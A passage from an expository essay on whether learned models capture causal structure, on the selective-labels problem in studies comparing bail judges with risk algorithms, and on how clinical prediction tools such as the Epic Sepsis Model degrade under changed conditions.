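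The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose a robot tries ten times to pick up a part with the same movement, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. Before it starts, it must choose one of two outcomes, "at most k successes" or "more than k". If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 6 to 7, which reveals a success rate of roughly 0.7. With more attempts, the estimate becomes more precise.

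Let P be the true probability of a result, n the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7 this gives:

| Steps in the longest goals | Largest error if the agent succeeds 90% as often as the best | Largest error if it succeeds 10% as often |
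|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that succeeds at very long tasks even a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have learned a lot about what its actions do. Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a small artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

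They also proved that an agent with only one-step goals doesn't need to have learned any of these probabilities. The main theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant and that the world's rules stay the same, and neither assumption is true of parole or medicine.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxed some of these requirements, so that agents need to perform well only on average and may choose partly at random. He showed that if part of the world is hidden, a competent agent still needs a memory that separates histories with different likely futures, although its choices may no longer reveal the world's exact rules. He also found that even a perfect agent's choices generally cannot reveal what would have happened to the same case under a different action, though they can reveal the effects of actions, Pearl's second level.

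Another limit is that a learned system may miss distinctions its training doesn't test. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never depend on the difference. Experiments on prediction support this.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Scientists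 could also use his law for problems other than predicting orbits.

To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the true forces and had it predict others. They then used software to search for a formula that fit the predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

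They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed a legal next move. But when the researchers trained one of them to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, though the mistaken board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned as much about the board as its training required. A 2022 study described by Richens and Everitt supports a more favourable view. Researchers found a representation of the Othello board inside a network and altered it. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. So that network was using its representation of the board, whether or not the representation would have helped it with a new task.

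The orbit network had not been trained on physics texts, so Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcome", and had to predict the rest. Their predictions were mostly poor across the five solar systems tested. The models' training data presumably contained Newton's law thousands of times, but they failed to recognize a case of it without the label. The test was small, newer models may do better, and a person given the same numbers might not think of gravity either.

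A group at Stanford then asked what had prevented the orbit network from learning about forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, made three changes. They gave their network positions as ordinary numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 separate bins per coordinate, since a network must learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. They added random errors to the positions during training, so that small mistakes would not build up. And they let the network see only the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

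next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Gravity determines the acceleration, so a network with only two positions has to work out something equivalent to the force. One with a long history can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. This table shows how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from the networks' internal activity, as an R²:

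| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same kind of network can therefore learn either Kepler's description or Newton's. The researchers knew which restriction to impose because they already knew Newton's laws, so this is weaker evidence that a network could discover an unknown law. Reading the force from a network's activity also does not show that the network would use it in a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

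The network with the long history also made the more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to errors in any one position. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suspect that the other network would do better in conditions unlike the training data, but they did not test this.

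### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The networks in both of these studies only watched. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to experiment by watching someone else do it. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments.

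One experiment used small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one system to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best action. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from records of these sessions, without acting itself.

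In all of the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the main influence on E. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies, including one that repeated whichever earlier action had given the highest value of E and one that relied on correlations. Since D had never affected E in training, the network could not have remembered the effect and must have learned it from its own experiments.

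A second test had ten variables, of which only five mattered, and the network received a list of those five. It learned to experiment once on each of the five and not on the others, even when the list was a combination it had never seen.

This result is compatible with Pearl's limit. The network learned a method from the records, but it learned the facts about each new system by intervening, and further tests confirmed that observation alone was not enough. The result does count against Felin and Holweg's view that only people can produce missing evidence. But the network had an expert to imitate and a short list of things to try, whereas the Wright brothers had to decide for themselves that the shape of a wing was worth varying.

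Lampinen and colleagues also report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply such strategies to new cases after being given a few worked examples with explanations. This matters because the text used to train language models describes a great many experiments. Chinchilla is old and weak by current standards.

### Causal parrots

People have written down much of what they know about causes, and a language model can learn it from that text. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested this in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) by giving GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asking which one affects the other. GPT-4 chose correctly for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. It also answered 92% of a set of short counterfactual questions correctly. The earlier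 methods tried to infer the direction from measurements, while GPT-4 was given only the names, so it was solving a different and arguably easier problem. The researchers also found signs that it had memorized part of the test.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues gave the sceptical interpretation in *Causal Parrots* (2023). In their view, a model learns correlations in text, and some of that text happens to state causal facts, such as "the air gets colder as you climb". The model can then repeat such a fact as it might repeat the capital of France.

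Recalling causal facts from text would be enough for many decisions. A model that could only repeat the medical literature could have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Recall fails when nobody has described the case, or when the facts of the case go against what is usually true.

*METER* (2026) tries to test for this with 4,145 short texts, each with three multiple-choice questions: one about what caused what, one about the effect of a new event, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. Because all three questions are about the same text, an unfamiliar subject cannot explain why a model does well on the first and badly on the third. Each question has five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

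*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to struggle with the third kind of question. Training data consist mainly of questions about actual facts, so a model may learn to answer those without learning how the answer changes when a fact does. This is a simplification, since historians, lawyers and novelists often write about what might have happened, but their writing rarely comes with a way to check the answer.

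### Whether the words refer to anything

Bender and Koller, who imagined the octopus on the telegraph cable, would object that a system trained on text does not mean anything by its answers, even when they are correct. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that the one at issue here is reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing it is about.

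They draw on theories in which a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A function comes from a history of selection. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is why hearts have survived, and its thumping noise is a side effect.

The internal states of a language model carry information about the world, because what people write depends partly on what happens. Training on text alone mostly selects states that help predict text. But developers usually then train the model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward true answers, this training preserves some states because they match the facts. Mollo and Millière conclude that such states can refer to things in the world, even if the system has no camera or body.

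One weakness is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the training will preserve any mistake they all share. But a historian's knowledge of ancient Rome also depends on other people's testimony, and few would deny that she is writing about Rome.

Bender and Koller could also reply that referring to something falls short of understanding it. Even understanding in their sense would not be enough for someone who has to make a decision. A system could have a state that refers to barometers and still forecast a storm whenever someone pumped the mercury down.

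### Telling recall from reasoning

A correct answer to a causal question does not show whether the system inferred it or recalled it from its training data. One example in *METER* concerns a procedure that opens a blocked artery in the heart. The model has to conclude that the procedure clears the blockage and so restores blood flow. It could infer this from the text, but its training data may also have included a cardiology textbook that explains it.

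The table about the prison course would make a better test if it used invented names for the course and the prisoners' conduct. The system would receive the table with a story in which either the conduct or the course came first, and the right advice would depend on which. A system that recalled only that courses usually help would give the same advice with either story. With 20 such problems and a coin toss to choose each story, a system that guessed would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts.

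Passing that test would show that a learned system can use a causal explanation that someone else supplies. To show that it can find one itself, researchers would have to let it experiment on something new whose causal links contradict its training, as Lampinen and colleagues did with D and E. The researchers could then tell it about a series of changes, as in the lamp example, and check whether its choices fit a single causal model and whether that model is correct.

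Outside the laboratory, researchers could ask a system to forecast the results of randomized trials that were reported after its training ended. Trials that surprised the experts would be the most informative. Before the 1989 trial, a system that relied on recall would probably have recommended the drugs for irregular heartbeats, as doctors did.

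## Bail decisions, where past decisions shaped the data

Meehl answered experts who thought they knew better than the formula by counting how often each was right. Nobody can complete that count for bail decisions, because some of the outcomes are missing. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him. A model trained on court records therefore learns only from people whom some judge chose to release, and researchers can test it only on such people. Its apparent advantage over judges could come from these gaps in the records.

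### Selective labels

Researchers call this problem selective labels. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome. Suppose 100 defendants have the same high risk score. A judge releases 50, of whom 10 fail to appear in court, and jails 50, of whom 30 would have failed to appear.

| | Defendants | Would fail to appear if released | Rate | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 10 | 20% | Yes |
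| Jailed | 50 | 30 | 60% | No |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | No |

The recorded failure rate is 20%, but the true rate is 40%. If a city relied on the records and released all 100 defendants, it would expect 20 to miss court, but 40 would. The judge was good at telling which defendants were likely to miss court, perhaps because of something she heard in the courtroom, and her skill made the whole group look safer than it was.

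Now suppose that only 10 of the 50 people in jail would have failed to appear. Then the judge did no better than a coin toss, and she jailed 40 people who would have come back. The records are the same in both cases, and on their own they are consistent with any true rate from 10% to 60%.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, complain that the older psychological studies of experts and formulas largely ignored this problem. Burgess's tally, for example, included only men who had been paroled. They also point out that the outcome is missing only when the model would release a defendant whom the judge jailed. If the model would jail a defendant whom the judge released, the records show what the defendant did.

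A second judge's decisions can help estimate how many of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear. Suppose a more lenient judge gets another 100 defendants with the same score, and chance alone decided who went to which judge. He releases 90, and 32 of them fail to appear. If he had released all 100, between 32 and 42 would have failed, depending on the ten he jailed. The same should be roughly true of the first judge's 100. Ten of the people she released failed to appear, so between 22 and 32 of the 50 she jailed would have failed if released. The range is now 44% to 64%, much narrower than before.

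### New York's judges and a learned model

Kleinberg and colleagues started with 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York City judges decided on a defendant's release. They set aside about a quarter for a final check and used most of the rest to train a model made of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. The model used the current charge, the criminal record, any earlier missed court dates and the defendant's age. Judges had all of this information, and they could also see the defendant and received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist.

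New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained the model to predict that outcome, which they call "crime" for short. Someone in jail cannot skip court, so the effect of jailing him is already known, and the judge mainly needs to predict whether he would appear if released. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

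Among the 1% of defendants with the highest risk predicted by the model, judges released 48.5%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% committed new crimes. These counts require no assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But they don't prove that the judges made a mistake, because a judge who hates to jail people before trial might release a defendant while expecting him to miss court.

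The researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones to tell reluctance to jail people from error in judging their risk. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse get similar defendants. A strict judge who ranked defendants correctly by risk would jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

For example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 fail to appear. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, six of whom failed to appear. Of the remaining 80, 12 failed to appear, compared with the strict judge's 15. The model selects people to jail only from those the lenient judge released, so the records show whether each of them failed to appear.

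In the real data, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of the extra defendants jailed could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did. Together, the four stricter groups of judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. If they had jailed the same number of people in order of predicted risk, they would have had 32.9% fewer.

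This comparison assumes that cases are assigned to judges as if at random, which is consistent with the defendants' recorded characteristics. It also assumes that the most lenient judges are no better than others at noticing things that are not in the records. Because the calculation starts from the lenient judges' choices, any such skill would make the model look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against such a skill, but they can't observe it directly.

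Their largest figures come from a simulation in which the model ranks everyone and the city releases people in that order. The city could jail as many people as before and have about 25% fewer missed court dates, or jail about 42% fewer people with the same rate of missed court dates. The model releases some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded facts. In the example of the 100 defendants, that would mean giving the 50 people in jail a failure rate of 20% instead of 60%.

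Both figures therefore depend on judges having noticed little of value that is missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues say the results are similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges noticed. The simulation also has judges follow the ranking in every case, which the researchers do not recommend.

Judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or reducing racial disparities in jail. But every category of crime fell in the simulation, including the most violent, and the city could reduce crime, jailing and racial disparities together. The researchers repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where most judges also had to consider new crimes. The gains were smaller, with either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

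Another result supports the older research on noise. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and released people in the order it expected judges to release them. This model clearly did better than the judges, as Goldberg had found with psychologists. Judges seem, on the whole, to have made worse decisions when they departed from their usual practice.

### How many judges make systematic mistakes

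These results describe New York's judges as a group. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tests each judge separately. He asks whether any set of priorities, combined with any private information about defendants, could explain that judge's decisions.

A judge might see two groups of defendants who are of the same race and age but have different criminal records. She releases some of the first group, and 45% of those fail to appear. She jails some of the second group, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 30% of those would have failed to appear. If she jails everyone above some level of risk, that level must be at least 45% based on the first group and at most 30% based on the second. Both can't be true, whatever she saw in the courtroom, so she must have misjudged the risk.

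By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examines the 25 judges with the most cases in more detail. Between five and eight failed the test, depending on which characteristics the researchers assumed a judge might care about for their own sake. When the outcome also included new arrests, 16 failed. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants near the bottom or top of the range of predicted risk, and no judge failed the test on defendants in the middle.

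The 20% is a minimum, because such a generous test will miss some mistakes. But the test could also find a mistake where there is none, because it assumes that facts such as the criminal record affect only the judge's forecast and not how much she minds jailing someone. A single parent may be more likely to miss court because she has no childcare, and a judge may be reluctant to jail her for the same reason. A judge who released many such parents could fail the test even if she forecast the risk accurately.

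In a 2022 draft of his paper, Rambachan also simulated handing decisions to an algorithm. He scored each policy on a weighted average of missed court dates and detention, assuming the worst about outcomes that nobody saw. Using the algorithm only where judges made systematic mistakes was never worse than leaving the decisions to them, and it improved the score by up to 20%. Replacing the judges entirely could improve the score or lower it by as much as 25%, depending on the weights. The evidence is therefore stronger for correcting judges at the extremes of risk than for replacing them. Replacing them looks best if jailed people resemble released ones.

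### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a risk score with a recommendation and often overrule it. The paper compares each judge's decisions with those based on the score alone at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the score-based alternative is to release the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge therefore does not look worse just for being more lenient than the recommendation.

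The score would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers again had to estimate missing outcomes, this time from the trend across judges. In the example with two judges, 10 of the 50 people released by the stricter judge failed to appear (20%), as did 32 of the 90 released by the more lenient one (36%). A straight line through these two points reaches 39% when all 100 people are released, close to the true 40%. The real estimates use many judges but also assume that the trend continues. They would be too low if the few people whom every judge jails are far more dangerous than the trend suggests. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else.

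When the judges overruled the score, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had made those decisions at random. On average, overruling the score raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. This agrees with the general finding that people with the final say usually do worse than a good model alone.

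The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information that the score lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for serious violence while on release.

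The better judges also beat a model of their own decisions, so their departures from their usual practice contained useful information. Lens-model studies typically find little or no such information, but their averages may hide exceptions, as an average over all of this city's judges would have.

A ban on overruling the score would therefore improve the decisions of most of these judges and worsen those of a few. The city could let only the best judges overrule it, but they would be hard to identify by background. They were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The city would have to measure each judge's results over enough cases to separate skill from luck.

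### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

All of these studies rely on existing differences between judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) instead reports early results from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. A judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, without paying any money. In a random half of the cases, the judge received a recommendation along with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal history.

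The researchers count cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a new crime after release on a signature, and release on a signature as a mistake if the person did commit one. The first kind of mistake can't be seen in any single case, but the experiment can still show whether the score made it more common. Because cases were assigned to the two halves of the experiment by chance, the number of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature should be about the same in both, though the number itself is unknown. If the judge releases 600 of these people on a signature without the score and 570 with it, the score has led to about 30 more unnecessary demands for bail.

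Seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy and changed few decisions. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The result is therefore better evidence about a judge who mostly kept to his or her own view than about what would happen if judges followed the score.

The experiment had no cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers calculated a range for how well it would have done. The records show whether the judge or the score was right when the score recommended bail and the judge released the person anyway, but not when the judge demanded bail and the score recommended release. The score was harsher than the judge, so most disagreements were of the first kind, which kept the range fairly narrow.

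Following the score alone would have meant requiring bail unnecessarily in significantly more cases than the judge did. For non-white arrestees, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The decisions of Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts, were too harsh as well. How bad this is depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. The data favour the judge over the score if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime, and favour neither at lower ratios.

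These results come from about 40% of the cases in the full trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### Why the results differ

The three main comparisons asked different questions:

| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | New York City | A large mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
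| Algorithm | Learned model, trained on local records | The city's existing risk score | Public Safety Assessment |
| Main outcome | Missed court date | Missed court date or new arrest | New crime |
| Judges | Many, grouped by leniency | Many, one at a time | One, with and without the score |
| How the algorithm decides | At the judges' release rate | At each judge's release rate | By its own recommendations |

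The last row may matter most. The first two studies ask whether the algorithm ranks people better than judges do. The Wisconsin trial tests the ranking together with a cutoff that officials chose. Suppose that 25 of 100 arrestees would commit a new crime if released on a signature:

| Who decides | People who must pay bail | Unnecessary bail | New crimes after release on a signature | Total mistakes |
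|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Score, with a harsh cutoff | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Score, with the judge's bail rate | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

This score ranks people better than the judge does, but its harsh cutoff leads to more mistakes. Something like this may have happened in Wisconsin, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a harsher cutoff should also mean that fewer people commit crimes after release on a signature. The trial found no clear sign of that.

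The algorithms also differ. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of New York cases can find combinations of facts that a short points system misses. Kleinberg and colleagues report that their model's gains were 25% larger than those of logistic regression, a much simpler formula, on the same data. But logistic regression also beat the judges, so complexity alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

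Another possibility is that the Wisconsin judge was unusually good. If one judge in ten can beat the score, as in the mid-Atlantic city, a trial with one judge could easily have included one of them. A judge in a smaller county, with time to consider each case, might well do better than one in a crowded New York courtroom, though none of the studies tests this.

The outcomes are not interchangeable either, since someone who rarely misses court may still be likely to commit a new crime. Even "failure to appear" covers very different behaviour, from missing a bus to leaving the state. *Defining Flight Risk*, an article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, points out that risk tools often equate missing a court date with fleeing.

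The Wisconsin definition of a correct decision also doesn't account for whether bail changes what a defendant does. Jail stops a defendant from skipping court, but someone who pays cash bail goes home and can still commit a crime. Requiring bail from that person counts as correct if he would have offended after release on a signature, even if paying bail changes nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Removing it would require knowing what each person would do under both decisions, which takes stronger assumptions than a trial like theirs can justify.

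Despite these differences, two of the studies agree about where an algorithm is most useful. Rambachan and Ludwig found the clearest mistakes at the extremes of predicted risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge should see the score only when several risk measures are high. Even this would have reduced mistakes by only about one case in 100.

### A study that would settle the disagreement

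The best way to find out what jailed people would have done is to release some of them at random. Judges would record their decisions as usual. A lottery would then release a small share of the people they had decided to jail, excluding those accused of the most serious crimes. Nobody would go to jail because of the lottery. If it released 200 of 1,000 such people and 120 failed to appear, the estimated failure rate if all 1,000 had been released would be about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points.

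With these outcomes, researchers could evaluate any algorithm at any cutoff without letting it decide any cases. They could run the Public Safety Assessment and a model like Kleinberg and colleagues' on the same defendants and compare both with the judges at the same release rate. To learn whether algorithms help judges, they would also show judges the recommendations in a random half of the cases. They should record missed court dates, actual flight and new crimes separately. Before the study begins, the city should say how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

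The study would need many judges and thousands of cases. Suppose following the score reduced misconduct among released people from 16% to 13.6%, about the size of the average effect in the mid-Atlantic city. Researchers would need about 3,400 released people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. The Wisconsin data covered only 1,891 cases in total. Identifying the judges who do better than the score would require a similar number of released people for each judge, which would probably take several years to collect.

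Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. It reduced the total time people spent in jail by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant change in new arrests. The program shows that a state can release people by a fixed rule and learn from the results. But it covered only low-level cases, and in New York the judges and the model disagreed most about people at high risk.

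A lottery that included high-risk people would test the assumption behind New York's largest figures. If the people it released missed court about as often as other released defendants with similar records, the simulated gains would be believable. If they missed court three times as often, as in the example of the 100 defendants, the judges had noticed something important that was not in the records. Researchers could then ask the judges to write it down and test whether a model that included it did as well as they did.

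## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

Kleinberg and colleagues trained their bail model on New York cases from 2008 to 2013 and tested it on other cases from the same courts and years. A city that adopted it now would use it on people arrested more than a decade later, under different laws. A judge who learned her job in those years would face the same change. Many studies show that models get worse when conditions change, but few have tested whether people get worse too on the same unfamiliar cases.

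### When fewer patients are ill

Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It is positive for 90% of people who are ill and negative for 90% of those who are not. A hospital clinic and a family practice each give the test to 1,000 patients. At the clinic, 20% of the patients are ill, compared with 2% at the family practice.

| | Hospital clinic (20% ill) | Family practice (2% ill) |
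|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a positive test | 180 | 18 |
| Not ill, with a positive test | 80 | 98 |
| Positive tests that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The test separates ill people from healthy ones as well as before, but most of its positive results are now false. The estimated probability of illness is easy to correct if someone knows the new base rate. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the clinic, the odds rise from 20 to 80, or 0.25, to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. In the family practice, they rise from 2 to 98, or about 0.02, to 0.18, which is a probability of 16%.

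People often neglect the base rate when they interpret a test result. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 people gave it, and the most common answer was 95%. When the base rate changes, a formula gives a more accurate answer than most people do, provided that someone enters the new rate.

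### When the same result means something else

Now suppose the base rate at the hospital clinic stays at 20%, but a new virus makes the test positive in many people who do not have the disease, so specificity falls to 60%. The clinic gets 180 true positives and 320 false positives, so only 36% of its positive results are correct.

To get that figure, the clinic needs data on new patients whose true condition it knows, because reweighting the old records cannot produce it. Of the patients in those records with a positive test, 69% were ill, and counting each of these patients twice or ten times leaves the share at 69%. Correcting for the base rate does not help either, because the base rate has not changed.

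Correcting for the wrong kind of change would do harm, and the number of positive tests does not show which kind has happened. Half of the clinic's patients now test positive, up from 26%. If the staff assume that the test works as before, they will conclude that half of their patients are ill, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. They will then tell people who test positive that they have a 90% chance of being ill, when the true figure is 36%.

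### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that updates hospital patients' sepsis risk scores every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

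Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations (7%). With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, not much more than the 7% among all patients. Doctors had treated many of the flagged patients with sepsis in time without the model's help. According to the study's abstract, the model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

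The Michigan hospital's result was not unusual. The systematic review pooled three studies, one of which covered nine hospitals, and found an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings, saying the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. If tuning means choosing a better score at which to trigger the alert, it could change how many patients the model misses but could not raise the AUC, which does not depend on any one cutoff.

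The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the discrepancy on Epic's use of billing codes, according to Healthcare Innovation (2021). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers grants that Epic's analysis was not wrong but argues that billing codes alone are too imprecise to define sepsis and its onset.

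Timing matters because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate even though the doctor learns nothing new from it.

### Shift or poor validation?

A later study shows how much these choices can matter. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

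Changing the definition therefore shifted the AUC by up to 0.09, and changing the timing shifted it by 0.14, at the same hospitals. Michigan's AUC of 0.63 was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range. The newer model may behave differently, but these figures make it plausible that most of the gap came from how Epic had tested its model. Better validation could have revealed this before any hospital started using the model.

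The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis throughout. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some of these hospitals probably had harder cases, such as patients who arrived with several other illnesses and developed sepsis days later. Doctors might find those cases harder too.

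The clearest example of changed conditions came with COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Patients with an alert, per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

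Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so fewer of their patients were fairly healthy. If only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

The study did not measure whether the alerts were right. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so a higher rate of alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against a virus. Like the clinic with twice as many positive tests, the hospitals could see that something had changed, but they could not determine from the count what an alert now meant.

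### The second version

Epic released the new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the four health systems, they set the alert at whatever score caught 60% of the sepsis cases in each place:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
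|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |
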